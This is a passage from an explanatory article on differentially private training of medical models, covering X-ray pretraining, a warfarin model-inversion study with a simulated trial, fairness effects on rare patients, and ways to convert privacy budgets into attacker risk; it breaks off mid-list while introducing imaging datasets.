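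A model often has to work at a hospital that contributed no training data. To test this, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained models on four datasets and tested them on a fifth. At ε ≤ 1, models pretrained on chest X-rays reached an average AUROC of 76.5%, and those pretrained on photographs reached 62.9%. Without differential privacy, the averages for all four kinds of pretrained model were between 78.5% and 80.3%. Privacy lowered the AUROC of models pretrained on chest X-rays by two to four points at a new hospital, which is less than it did on patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data.

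The advantage disappeared on a German dataset of mainly intensive care X-rays, where models that started from photographs scored 67.4% and those that started from the Boston X-rays scored 66.2%. The Boston patients had gone to an emergency department, so the starting images may need to come from patients similar to the new hospital's, as well as show the same part of the body.

### Whether the starting images are protected

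Developers usually treat the images used to pretrain a network as public, so the privacy guarantee covers only the patients whose data is used in later training. Florian Tramèr and other computer scientists have criticised this convention. X-rays used for pretraining are also patient data, and web images can show people who never agreed to this use.

A second criticism is that researchers often test private training on ordinary photographs, with models already trained on a much larger collection of such photographs. Good results in these tests may be weak evidence of how well private training works on medical images. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' results support this criticism for chest X-rays, since both networks first trained on non-medical images lost far more accuracy than the one first trained on X-rays.

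Private pretraining addresses the first criticism. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also used DP-SGD to pretrain on the Boston X-rays, with an ε of 7.93 and a δ of 6 × 10⁻⁶ for each image. This lowered the final models' AUROC by about five points at every privacy budget. They still did better than models pretrained on photographs in all 20 combinations of dataset and budget, and better than models pretrained on unlabelled web images in 18 of them.

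The model loses more accuracy when both groups of patients have a privacy guarantee. AUROC falls from 87.1% with no privacy at either stage to 77.2% with DP-SGD at both, a loss of about 10 points instead of 5. The Boston patients also get a much weaker guarantee than the new hospital's patients.

A hospital could accept this loss of accuracy if someone published a privately trained network for everyone to start from. The developer would spend the Boston patients' privacy budget once, and any number of hospitals could build on the network without spending more of it. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that developers of open medical models do this.

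### Health records and medical text

For health records, the results are fewer and harder to compare. In one study that Mohammadi and colleagues list, a model's AUROC on tables of patient data fell from about 98% to 70% at ε = 1, but only to 92% at ε = 10. In another, on predicting how long patients would survive, the error, measured by the integrated Brier score, rose from about 17 to 21 at ε = 1 and to 18 at ε = 8. Both fit the general pattern of large losses near ε = 1 and smaller ones near ε = 10.

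The study of synthetic health records in the earlier table does not fit this pattern. AUROC fell from 80% to 66% at ε = 1 and was only 68% at ε = 10. The researchers generated artificial patients with a GAN, so the results reflect both the added noise and whatever the GAN failed to learn. They cannot show how well a model would perform if a hospital trained it directly on the real records with DP-SGD.

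There is even less evidence on doctors' notes and other clinical text. Only one of the studies in the review's lists of methods used free text, and the review's comparison of accuracy at different privacy budgets does not include it. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues cite research showing that training only a few parameters helps private language models in general. The results for X-rays may not carry over to clinical notes, or to records that follow a patient over many years, which Mohammadi and colleagues also describe as little studied.

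### A private model for choosing a drug dose

Accuracy scores do not show how many patients a less accurate model would harm. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) estimated this for warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little can leave a patient at risk of stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Doctors usually start everyone on the same dose and adjust it over several weeks, using blood tests.

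The warfarin dose a patient needs depends partly on two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. An international consortium collected data on warfarin patients from 21 sites in nine countries and used linear regression to predict each patient's dose from these genes and factors such as age, height, weight, race and other medicines. A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Fredrikson and colleagues trained such a model on 2,644 of the patients and kept 853 others for testing. Without differential privacy, its predictions were off by 15.9% on average.

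They first showed that someone could use the model to guess a patient's genes. In their attack, which they called model inversion, the attacker has the model and knows the patient's actual dose and some background facts. The attacker also knows how common each value is among the patients and how large the model's errors usually are. The attack then works as follows:

1. List every combination of the unknown facts, including the gene variant.
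2. Use the model to calculate a dose for each combination.
3. Give each combination a weight, which is larger if its values are common and if the calculated dose is close to the patient's actual dose.
4. Add up the weights for each gene variant and choose the variant with the highest total.

As a formula, the total for a variant *g* is

score(g) = Σ π(y, f(x)) × p₁(x₁) × … × p_d(x_d)

The sum covers every combination *x* that includes *g* and matches the known facts. The patient's actual dose is *y*, the model's prediction is f(x), and π is the probability of the actual dose given that prediction. Each p is the share of patients with that value.

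VKORC1 has three possible combinations of variants, and an attacker who always guessed the most common one would be right for 36% of patients. An attacker using the model was right for up to 58%. For CYP2C9, the attack did no better than always guessing the most common variant, which is right for about 75% of patients.

The attack relied mainly on the general relationship between the gene and the dose, not on a patient's own record. For VKORC1, it was only about three percentage points more accurate on patients in the training data than on others. Differential privacy does not promise to hide this general relationship, but Fredrikson and colleagues wanted to know whether the noise would hide it anyway.

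They made the regression private with the functional mechanism. Linear regression finds the coefficients that minimise a formula for the total error, and this mechanism adds Laplace noise to the numbers in that formula before minimising it. Their second method builds synthetic patients from noisy counts and trains an ordinary regression on them. They trained 100 private models with each method at each of five budgets, from ε = 0.25 to ε = 100.

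With private regression at ε = 1, the attacker guessed VKORC1 only about five percentage points more accurately than without a model. At ε = 20, the attack worked nearly as well as on the non-private model. The synthetic patient data revealed more about the gene than private regression did at every ε.

### The simulated trial

Fredrikson and colleagues then simulated a clinical trial to see what the private models would do to patients. They drew patients from the 853 in the test group and gave each one three different treatments in the simulation:

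- **Standard:** 10 mg a day for the first two days, the same for everyone.
- **Genetic:** twice the daily dose predicted by the non-private model for the first two days.
- **Private:** the same as the genetic treatment, but with a private model.

From day 3, a standard set of rules adjusted the dose after simulated blood tests. Through day 7, the genetic and private treatments also scaled these adjustments by the model's prediction. From day 8 to day 90, all three treatments followed the same rules.

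A second model, based on earlier research into how the body absorbs and responds to warfarin, calculated how quickly each patient's blood would clot. Doctors measure this with a number called the INR, which is about 1 without the drug and should be between 2 and 3 for most patients taking it. Fredrikson and colleagues used published figures to convert each day's INR into risks of stroke, bleeding and death, then added up the risks over the 90 days.

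The table compares the private treatments with the standard fixed dose.

| ε | Private regression: stroke and death | Private regression: bleeding | Synthetic patients: stroke and death | Synthetic patients: bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| 1 | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| 5 | Higher | Higher | Higher | No significant increase |
| 20 | Lower | No significant difference | Lower | Lower |
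| 100 | Lower | No significant difference | Lower | Lower |

At an ε of 5 or less, the risks were up to 1.26 times those of the fixed dose. A hospital using such a model would do more harm than one using the fixed dose, which reveals nothing about anyone's genes. At the values of ε where private models seemed to help patients, the attack worked almost as well as it did without differential privacy. Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that no value of ε was reasonable for this purpose with the methods they tested.

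The trial was simulated, so its results depend on its model of how the body responds to warfarin. A real doctor might also overrule an implausible starting dose. The benefit of the non-private model was uncertain too, because real trials had not yet confirmed that genetic information improved warfarin treatment. But the study compared the private model with the treatment patients would otherwise receive, which few studies of private medical models do. This comparison is useful because whether a small loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on how much better the model still is than the alternative.

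### A better method for the same data

The functional mechanism turned out to be a poor choice. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) applied a simpler method, output perturbation, to the same data. This method trains the regression normally, then adds noise to the finished coefficients. Unlike a neural network, the warfarin model has only about 14 coefficients, and its sensitivity has a simple limit.

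The limit depends on regularisation, a penalty that discourages large coefficients. It makes the model less responsive to any one record. If one patient's record replaces another, the coefficients move by a distance of at most

Δ = (12R + 8) / (λn)

Here *n* is the number of patients, λ is the strength of the penalty, and *R* is the maximum length of the coefficient vector. More patients or a stronger penalty reduce the noise, but if the penalty is too strong, the model's predictions don't reflect real differences between patients.

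At ε = 0.2, Wu and colleagues report a mean squared error of 1.82, compared with 22.57 for the functional mechanism. The 1.82 comes from an idealised version of their method, for which they chose λ and *R* by trying many values on the real data without counting the privacy loss. They also tested a version with settings fixed in advance, which keeps the privacy guarantee. They report that its error was never more than 0.1 higher than the idealised version's, and was close to the non-private model's even at ε = 0.1.

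That last result is hard to reconcile with their formula. With their settings for ε = 0.1 (*R* = 1, λ of about 0.22 and about 3,000 patients), the noise vector would have an average length of about 4.3, while the coefficient vector can be no longer than 1. The typical error from noise would be larger than the largest prediction the model could make. Either the experiments used less noise than the formula requires, or some other step kept the errors small.

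Wu and colleagues also repeated the simulated trial and found much smaller risks of stroke, bleeding and death than with the functional mechanism. But the functional mechanism had harmed simulated patients, so a hospital would still need to know whether the new model does better than the fixed dose.

The more accurate private model was also easier to attack. At ε = 0.2, the attacker guessed VKORC1 correctly for 45% of patients with the idealised version, compared with 35% with the functional mechanism, which protected patients' genes mainly by making the model useless. Wu and colleagues argue that this trade-off is unavoidable. If the gene strongly affects the dose, any model that predicts doses well must reflect that relationship, and an attacker can use it to infer the gene from the dose.

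*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) gives a more favourable result for the same data because it measures a different risk, which is how much a patient's own record reveals. It treats the attack as a choice among three possible models, one for each version of the patient's VKORC1 gene. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the coefficients gave meaningful protection against this attack and left the predictions accurate enough. The published model can still help others guess a patient's genes even when her own record is well protected.

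### Missed findings and false alarms

Nobody has run a similar trial for the chest X-ray models, but Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the extra mistakes. They report each model's sensitivity (the share it flags of the X-rays that show a finding) and specificity (the share it leaves unflagged of those that don't). The table converts these into mistakes per 1,000 X-rays with the finding and per 1,000 without it.

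| Starting point | Missed, no privacy | Missed, ε ≤ 1 | False alarms, no privacy | False alarms, ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 190 | 221 | 219 | 279 |
| Chest X-rays, with DP-SGD | 229 | 243 | 239 | 341 |
| Web images without labels | 224 | 271 | 223 | 366 |
| Labelled photographs | 213 | 334 | 245 | 409 |

For every 1,000 sick patients, the best private model would miss about 31 more than the same model without privacy. A model first trained on photographs would miss about 121 more. These figures are approximate because the averages include the "no finding" label, where a miss means failing to identify a healthy person's X-ray as healthy.

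Most of the extra mistakes would be false alarms, since most patients do not have any given disease. Suppose a hospital examines 1,000 people, 100 of whom have fluid around the lungs, and the average rates apply. Privacy would lead to about 3 more missed patients and 54 more false alarms with the best starting point, or about 12 and 148 with photographs as the starting point.

The hospital could miss fewer patients by lowering the alarm threshold, but would then get even more false alarms. If a radiologist reads every X-ray, they will still catch some of the findings the model misses, and the main drawback may be the time spent checking healthy people. If the hospital uses the model to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, a patient the model misses may wait longer for treatment.

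## Which patients bear the loss of accuracy

A model that loses three points of accuracy overall may lose almost nothing for most patients and a great deal for those with an unusual form of a disease. Differentially private training makes such an uneven loss more likely, but how much more depends on the data and how well the developer trains the model.

### How clipping and noise affect rare cases

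DP-SGD shortens every gradient that is longer than the clipping limit C. A patient's gradient is long when the model's prediction for that patient is badly wrong. During training, a model soon learns to predict common cases well but keeps getting rare ones wrong, so clipping mostly shortens the gradients of unusual patients.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 950 patients with the common form of a disease and 50 with a rare form. The model already recognises the common form, so those patients' gradients have a length of 0.5, while the rare patients' gradients have a length of 10. For simplicity, every step uses all 1,000 patients, the gradients within each group point in the same direction, and the two groups' gradients affect different parameters. The clipping limit is 1, and each parameter receives noise with a standard deviation of 25.

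| | 950 common cases | 50 rare cases |
|---|---|---|
| Combined pull before clipping | 475 | 500 |
| Combined pull after clipping | 475 | 50 |
| Noise | 25 | 25 |
| Noise relative to the clipped pull | 5% | 50% |

Before clipping, the two groups have about the same influence on the model. Clipping removes nine-tenths of the rare group's influence and none of the common group's.

The rare group would be at a disadvantage even without clipping. If all 1,000 gradients had a length of 0.5, the rare patients' combined pull would be 25, the same size as the noise. The noise is equally large for both groups, but the common group has 19 times as many patients to outweigh it.

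Some patterns occur in only one patient. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of 250 million patients in which almost a quarter of those with high blood pressure had a sequence of treatments that nobody else had. To predict well for such a patient, a model may have to memorise the patient's record, which differential privacy is meant to prevent.

### An early warning from intensive care

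Suriyakumar and colleagues tested private training on 21,877 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, a hospital database, and on 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. They used a strict privacy budget and a very loose one (ε above 100,000) that guarantees no privacy in practice. The table gives the AUROC for logistic regression on the intensive-care data and for a neural network on the X-rays.

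| Prediction | No privacy | Very loose budget | Strict budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 82% | 76% | 60% (ε = 3.5) |
| Stay of more than three days | 69% | 66% | 60% (ε = 3.5) |
| Need for a drug to raise blood pressure | 90% | 87% | 77% (ε = 0.9) |
| 14 findings on chest X-rays | 84% | 51% | 49% (ε = 0.8) |

At the same ε, the model lost 22 points in predicting death but only 9 in predicting a stay of more than three days. Fewer than one patient in ten died, whereas about half stayed that long. Suriyakumar and colleagues concluded that private training loses the information in rare cases and was not ready for use in health care.

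The X-ray result is weaker evidence for this. The model's accuracy was close to chance even at an ε of 174,000, and later researchers trained useful private models on the same images, so the way this network was trained probably caused much of the failure.

Suriyakumar and colleagues then compared Black with white patients in intensive care, and women with men on the X-rays. They used four standard fairness measures: the differences between groups in AUROC, in the share of patients flagged, in the share of sick patients flagged and in the share of healthy patients not flagged. Privacy had no clear effect on any of them. The researchers think this is because the private models had become so inaccurate, since a model that guesses is about equally bad for everyone.

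They therefore also measured influence, which is how much each patient in the training data helps or harms the prediction for a patient in the test data. Retraining the model without each patient in turn would take too long, so they estimated the effect with a formula:

influence = ∇L(test)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(train)

Here ∇L(train) is the training patient's gradient, which shows how that patient pulls on the parameters. *H* describes the curvature of the model's total error, and its inverse converts the pull into a shift in the parameters. Multiplying that shift by the test patient's gradient gives its effect on the test patient's error. With this sign convention, a positive number means the training patient reduces that error. A group's influence is the sum over its members. The formula requires a smooth error function with a single minimum, so Suriyakumar and colleagues applied it only to logistic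 regression, for predicting death.

Without differential privacy, the records of patients who had died helped this prediction most, with an average influence of 2.28. Under the strict privacy budget, their influence fell to 0.04, and survivors' records became the most helpful. For predictions about Black patients, the influence of Black patients' records fell from 0.44 to 0.12, and white patients' records became the most helpful.

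These averages are uncertain because influence varied far more between test patients than the averages changed. White patients' average influence on predictions for Black patients also fell, from 0.48 to −0.40, so on average White patients' records became harmful to those predictions. These results describe a model with an AUROC of 60%, which no hospital would use. They show that minority records can lose influence without any standard fairness measure revealing it, but they don't show that a good private model would treat Black patients worse.

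Clipping and noise are the more likely cause of the uneven loss of accuracy, and a developer can partly make up for both. Suriyakumar and colleagues instead blame group privacy, the rule that a guarantee of ε for one patient becomes kε for *k* patients. Group privacy can't be the main reason at these budgets. With ε = 3.5, the bound for a group of only ten patients allows a result to become more than a quadrillion times as likely, which hardly restricts what a model can learn about them.

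### Better-trained models

Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, argued that the unequal losses in earlier work came from poorly performing private models rather than from privacy itself. They took a network trained on 14 million photographs and fine-tuned it on chest X-rays with DP-SGD. They used much larger batches than usual, tuned the noise level, averaged the parameters over training and chose a network designed to work without batch normalisation.

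On CheXpert, the Stanford dataset, their model reached an AUROC of 90.0% without differential privacy, 89.2% at ε = 8 and 86.3% at ε = 1. The loss at ε = 1 was 3.7 points, whereas models pretrained on photographs in the 2026 pretraining study lost almost 18 points on average at a similar privacy budget. Training methods can therefore greatly affect the size of the loss.

Berrada and colleagues divided the patients in MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, by combinations of age, sex and race. For each subgroup they calculated how far its AUROC fell below the overall figure, averaged over 20 training runs. At ε = 8 these shortfalls were about the same as in the non-private models. They report similar results for smaller values of ε, for CheXpert and for models trained from scratch on smaller datasets.

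The average difference between private and non-private models was close to zero for subgroups of every size, but individual results varied more among small subgroups. A hospital uses one trained model, not the average of 20, so its model could still be less accurate for a small subgroup. Berrada and colleagues acknowledge that a subgroup may need a minimum size for their result to hold, and advise developers to check each application.

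### Results by age and sex

The following year, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) published separate results for each sex and age group in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*. They started from a network trained on the Boston X-rays and used 193,311 chest X-rays from a German hospital, with eight labels for findings such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. The table gives the AUROC for each group of patients.

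| Patients | Share of training images | No privacy | ε = 7.89 | ε = 0.29 | Points lost at ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 66% | 89.5% | 87.1% | 82.7% | 6.8 |
| Women | 34% | 90.1% | 87.7% | 83.9% | 6.2 |
| Under 30 | 3% | 91.6% | 89.7% | 86.5% | 5.2 |
| 30–59 | 28% | 91.0% | 89.0% | 85.2% | 5.8 |
| 60–69 | 24% | 89.7% | 87.3% | 83.0% | 6.7 |
| 70–79 | 32% | 88.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% | 7.1 |
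| 80 and over | 14% | 88.2% | 85.5% | 81.3% | 6.9 |

Patients under 30 were by far the smallest group, yet they lost the least accuracy. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that young people's X-rays are easier to read, because older patients more often have several diseases or a visible pacemaker and find it harder to hold the right position. Young patients also have much in common with everyone else, so the model can learn what pneumonia looks like in them partly from older patients' images. The 50 rare cases in the earlier example depended on parameters that no other patients' data was training, so the model could not learn about them in this way.

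The researchers conclude that privacy largely does not amplify discrimination by age or sex. The table supports this for sex, but the conclusion is slightly too favorable for age, because the gap between the youngest and oldest groups grew from 3.5 points without privacy to 4.2 at ε = 7.89 and 5.2 at ε = 0.29.

They also found that the loss for each diagnosis had almost no correlation with the number of images showing it (0.06) but some correlation with how hard the diagnosis was without privacy (0.44). They compared only eight diagnoses, so a correlation of 0.44 could easily arise by chance. In their review, Mohammadi and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a finding about patient subgroups. The correlation is still consistent with how clipping works, because a model makes larger errors on hard cases and clipping then cuts their gradients more.

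The same researchers trained models to detect pancreatic cancer on 975 abdominal CT scans, without a pretrained network. At ε = 0.29, accuracy was 9.0 points higher for the youngest quarter of patients than for the rest, and 9.5 points lower for the second-oldest quarter. Without differential privacy, neither group differed from the rest by more than about a point. Each quarter had only about 80 test patients, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that combining a small dataset with a strict privacy budget risks uneven accuracy across patient groups.

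The pattern was less regular for speech recordings. In *Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders*, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2024) trained models on recordings from 2,839 German speakers, some of whom had a speech disorder or a cleft lip and palate. The next table shows how accurately the models detected cleft lip and palate in two age groups.

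| Age | No privacy | ε = 7.51 | ε = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 99.8% | 96.1% | 89.7% |
| 15–29 | 97.8% | 87.4% | 86.2% |
| Gap | 2.1 points | 8.7 points | 3.4 points |

The gap was widest at the looser budget, then narrowed only because the children's results got worse. The training data included 290 children with the condition but only 37 people aged 15 to 29, so the smaller group lost most of its accuracy first. For dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech, the gap between women and men instead kept growing as the budget tightened, from 1.0 point without privacy to 1.9 at ε = 7.51 and 6.5 at ε = 0.87. A researcher who tested only one budget would have missed one of these two problems.

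There is less evidence from other kinds of scan. *Fair and Private CT Contrast Agent Detection* (Kaess, Ziller and colleagues, 2025) showed that software for detecting contrast agent in CT scans can discriminate against demographic groups. This is a problem with automated detection in general, and doesn't by itself show that privacy makes the discrimination worse.

### The same patients are the easiest to identify

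Patients with unusual features are easy to find in the data, so protecting them less to let the model learn more from them would put their privacy at risk.

*An Analytical Approach to Privacy and Performance Trade-Offs in Healthcare Data Sharing* (Wei, Benson and Capan, 2025) examined the records of 119,871 patients from two US hospitals. The records already met the federal de-identification rules. The study counted a patient as vulnerable if fewer than ten people in the data shared the same age, gender, race, ethnicity, number of hospital visits and days in hospital. By this definition, 41,445 patients (35%) were vulnerable, including nearly half of those over 70, nearly half of Black patients, and almost everyone who was Hispanic or had visited more than twice.

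These patients were also more likely to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that the researchers wanted to predict. Of the vulnerable patients, 20.9% had sepsis, compared with 16.7% of the whole sample, which included five patients without sepsis for every patient with it.

Wei and colleagues then removed the vulnerable patients and trained six kinds of model on the rest. Recall, the share of sepsis patients a model finds, fell from 60% to 35% for a random forest and from 62% to 43% for logistic regression. Only naive Bayes found more sepsis patients than before, and its alarms became much less reliable. Some of the decline may have come from having less data and fewer sepsis cases, but a hospital that leaves out its most identifiable patients to protect them risks a worse model.

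The study did not test differential privacy. Its solution was to keep every patient and blur the six identifying columns, which changed most results by less than 2%. But it left the other 100 columns unchanged, including 30 on medical history. Anyone who knows a few of a patient's earlier illnesses could still pick out their record, so the method has the same weakness as k-anonymity.

Suriyakumar and colleagues object on ethical grounds to giving unusual patients weaker privacy protection. They give the example of Black mothers in the United States, who, according to figures they cite, die in childbirth at three times the rate of white mothers. They argue that such a woman should not have to choose between a model that might reveal an earlier abortion and one that leads to worse care.

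### What developers can do about it

Raising the clipping limit can restore the rare group's pull, but the noise has to grow in proportion to the limit. In the example of 950 common and 50 rare cases, a limit of 10 would raise the rare group's pull from 50 to 500 and the noise from 25 to 250. The noise would still be half as large as the rare group's pull, and it would now be more than half as large as the common group's too. The groups would become more equal mainly because the common cases lose accuracy.

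Developers often give rare cases more weight in training. If they do this by multiplying the error before clipping, it has no effect on gradients that already exceed the limit, because a gradient of length 100 is still clipped to 1. They could instead raise the clipping limit from 1 to 10 for the rare group alone and leave the noise at 25. This would make the rare patients' influence ten times as large, but it would also increase their privacy loss at each step roughly tenfold. Putting them into batches more often also increases their ε.

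Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend tracking each patient's privacy loss separately, because the standard method assumes the worst case for everyone. In the example, a common patient's gradient is only half the allowed length, so that patient's actual privacy loss is smaller than the stated ε. The rare patients' gradients reach the limit, so they have no unused privacy budget. Separate accounting may allow more training on common cases, but it can't give rare patients more influence at the same level of protection.

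Collecting more rare cases helps without weakening anyone's guarantee, and the benefit depends on their number rather than their share of the data. With 9,500 common and 500 rare cases, the rare group's clipped pull would be 500, and the same noise would be only 5% of it. A single hospital can rarely find that many patients with a rare disease, which is a reason for hospitals to train models together.

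Pretraining reduces the overall loss of accuracy, and in the German X-ray study it seemed to help under-represented groups most. The speech researchers tested pretraining on 100 Spanish speakers, half of whom had Parkinson's disease. The non-private model had an AUROC of 83.3%. A private model pretrained on photographs reached 73.3% at ε = 7.4, while one pretrained on 360 hours of English speech from healthy speakers reached 80.3% at a stricter ε of 4.4. This shows only that pretraining helps with a small dataset, although the researchers describe it as helping under-represented groups.

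A hospital can also preserve accuracy for rare patients by using a non-private model internally and requiring differential privacy only for outside release, but these patients' privacy then depends on everyone with access following the rules. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest a similar approach, with a stricter standard for companies than for clinical researchers.

### How little has been tested

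Of the 74 studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed, only five examined fairness. The reviewers name three that did so at several privacy budgets, all with the same lead author. Their list omits the studies by Suriyakumar and Berrada, but even with these there is little evidence. It mostly concerns classification tasks and differences by age and sex, usually considered one at a time. Hardly anyone has tried training methods designed to keep differentially private medical models fair.

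The results are also hard to compare because researchers use the same name for different measures. The German X-ray study defines "statistical parity difference" as the difference in accuracy between two groups. Mohammadi and colleagues define it as the difference in how often the model gives each group a positive result. By the second definition, a model that correctly flags more old people than young people for a disease of old age would count as unfair.

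Small test groups also make it hard to tell which patients lose accuracy. The speech study had only 21 test speakers aged 15 to 29 with a cleft lip and palate. If a model detects 19 of 21 such patients, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 70% to 99%. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a model detects 90% of patients in one group but 85% in another, a researcher would need nearly 700 patients with the disease in each group.

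## How a privacy budget translates into risk for a patient

The privacy budget, ε, limits a ratio of probabilities that few patients or doctors could judge directly. Researchers therefore translate ε into an attacker's chance of success. That chance depends heavily on what the attacker already knows and wants to find out, so an ε of 10 can look almost worthless or fairly safe.

### From a suspicion to near certainty

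Suppose an employer suspects that a job applicant is in a registry of HIV patients, and puts the chance at *p*. The registry then publishes a result *s*. By Bayes' rule, the employer should now believe that the applicant is in the registry with probability

Pr[in | s] = p × Pr[s | in] / (p × Pr[s | in] + (1 − p) × Pr[s | out])

Here "in" and "out" mean that the data do or do not include the applicant's record. Under pure differential privacy (δ = 0), Pr[s | in] is at most e^ε times Pr[s | out]. Inserting that maximum and cancelling Pr[s | out] gives

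Pr[in | s] ≤ e^ε × p / (1 − p + e^ε × p)

In other words, the release can multiply the odds by at most e^ε.

| ε | Starting from 1% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 17% | 95% |
| 5 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.995% |

At ε = 1, the guarantee keeps a weak suspicion about a patient weak, but at ε = 10 it allows that suspicion to become near certainty. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, call the theoretical guarantee "essentially vacuous" once ε reaches about 7.

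An attacker can get this far with a single published count. In the earlier example, the attacker knew that 11 residents had a rare disease and wanted to know whether the last one did too. At ε = 10, the Laplace noise has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so an attacker who sees a published figure of 12.1 can be almost certain that the last resident has the disease.

Trained models are harder to attack than the worst-case guarantee suggests, partly because the definition assumes an attacker who knows every other record. Lowy and colleagues modelled an attacker who has a list of people twice as long as the dataset and knows only that a random half of them are in it. They studied the exponential mechanism, a method for choosing privately among options. For some simulated populations at ε = 7.5, this attacker could correctly judge whether someone was in the dataset at most 52.5% of the time,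 compared with 99.9% for one who knows all the other records.

The benefit shrank as the simulated people became more varied, because outliers are easier to detect. Patients with unusual records can therefore rely on it least. The benefit also depends on the other records staying secret.

### False alarms and missed patients

With Gaussian noise, even an attacker who knows every other record will rarely see a result that is at least e^ε times as likely with the patient's record as without it. Researchers measure what such an attacker can achieve by treating the attack as a statistical test. The attacker can err by naming someone who isn't in the data (a false alarm) or by overlooking someone who is (a missed detection). Under pure differential privacy, the detection rate can never exceed e^ε times the false-alarm rate.

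A full description of a method's privacy is a curve that gives an attacker's best possible detection rate at each false-alarm rate. A single ε can leave out much of this information, as Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) show in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* for a DP-SGD training run with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Those two numbers alone would allow an attacker to detect 99.95% of the people in the data at a 10% false-alarm rate, but the full curve puts the limit at 61%.

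They found that one number, μ, describes this curve almost perfectly. Under Gaussian differential privacy, detecting a patient is at least as hard as looking at one number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and deciding whether the curve is centred on 0 or on μ. For a count with Gaussian noise, μ is the sensitivity divided by the noise's standard deviation. The best detection rate is then

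detection rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate) + μ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The next table applies this to four budgets, using Gomez and colleagues' conversions from ε to μ at δ = 10⁻⁵. The third and fourth columns assume that the attacker starts from 50%.

| ε | μ | Correct guesses, judging by ε alone | Correct guesses, judging by μ | Detected at 1% false alarms, judging by μ |
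|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | up to 73% | up to 55% | up to 2% |
| 4 | 0.92 | up to 98% | up to 68% | up to 8% |
| 8 | 1.67 | up to 99.97% | up to 80% | up to 26% |
| 10 | 2.00 | up to 99.995% | up to 84% | up to 37% |

These limits still apply to an attacker who knows every other record, so they are lower only because they describe the noise more accurately. But an ε of 10 remains a weak guarantee for the few patients an attacker could detect with high confidence. An attacker who wrongly flags one in 10,000 people whose records were not used could correctly flag up to 4.3% of those whose records were. At that maximum, if each person had a 50% chance of being in the data to begin with, 99.8% of the flags would be correct.

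The description by μ also doesn't suit every procedure. Gomez and colleagues found that it fits DP-SGD well when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training runs for at least 400 steps, so a developer who uses less noise has to check the fit. It fits randomised response poorly, and it doesn't apply to procedures that can expose a whole record, such as the one that publishes a random patient's data.

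### One limit for several kinds of attack

Data-protection officers usually worry about more than membership. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, proved that the same curve also limits three other attacks: singling a person out, guessing one of their attributes and reconstructing their record. If an attacker would succeed with probability *b* without the release, then with it

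success ≤ 1 − f(b)

where f(b) is the smallest share of members that an attacker can miss at a false-alarm rate of *b*. A lucky guess made without the patient's record plays the part of a false alarm. Including the record can raise the chance of success only as far as the curve allows.

In the warfarin study, attackers guessed a patient's VKORC1 genotype correctly about 55% of the time even when the patient was not in the training data. With Gaussian noise, adding the patient's record to the training data could raise that rate to no more than 65% at ε = 1 and 96% at ε = 8.

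Earlier methods gave looser limits on how much an attacker can gain. For the state-level figures in the 2020 US census, with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the standard calculation gives a limit of more than 99 percentage points above the attacker's starting chance of success. A calculation based on Rényi differential privacy lowers the limit to 73 points, and Kulynych and colleagues' method lowers it to 52. SYNTHIA's *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an interview with two of the researchers from Lausanne University Hospital, gives another case in which the limit fell from 99% to 26%.

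A tighter bound on risk lets a data holder add less noise for the same risk, about 20% less in Kulynych and colleagues' experiments. They trained a language model to classify short texts as positive or negative, and allowed attackers a gain of at most 15 points. Accuracy rose from 52% with the Rényi calculation to 70% with theirs. A hospital can reduce the noise only if it has set a limit on risk, because a promise of a particular ε would require the same noise as before.

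The result also depends on the starting chance the analyst chooses. Kulynych and colleagues warn that a data holder could make the risk look small by choosing one that is too low, which they call "privacy theater". Even an honest analyst can misjudge the risk when a disease is rare. If one person in 10,000 has a disease, guessing that a patient does not have it is right 99.99% of the time. Publishing everyone's exact diagnosis would improve on that by only 0.01 percentage points, but it would expose every patient with the disease.

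### Medical images at budgets of a billion

Membership inference assumes that the attacker already has the patient's record. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, argue that patients care more about whether someone could recover their images from a model. They tested how much noise is needed to prevent that, using three datasets that the preprint, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), describes in more detail:

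- **RadImageNet** has over 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images, which the model sorts into 165 categories.
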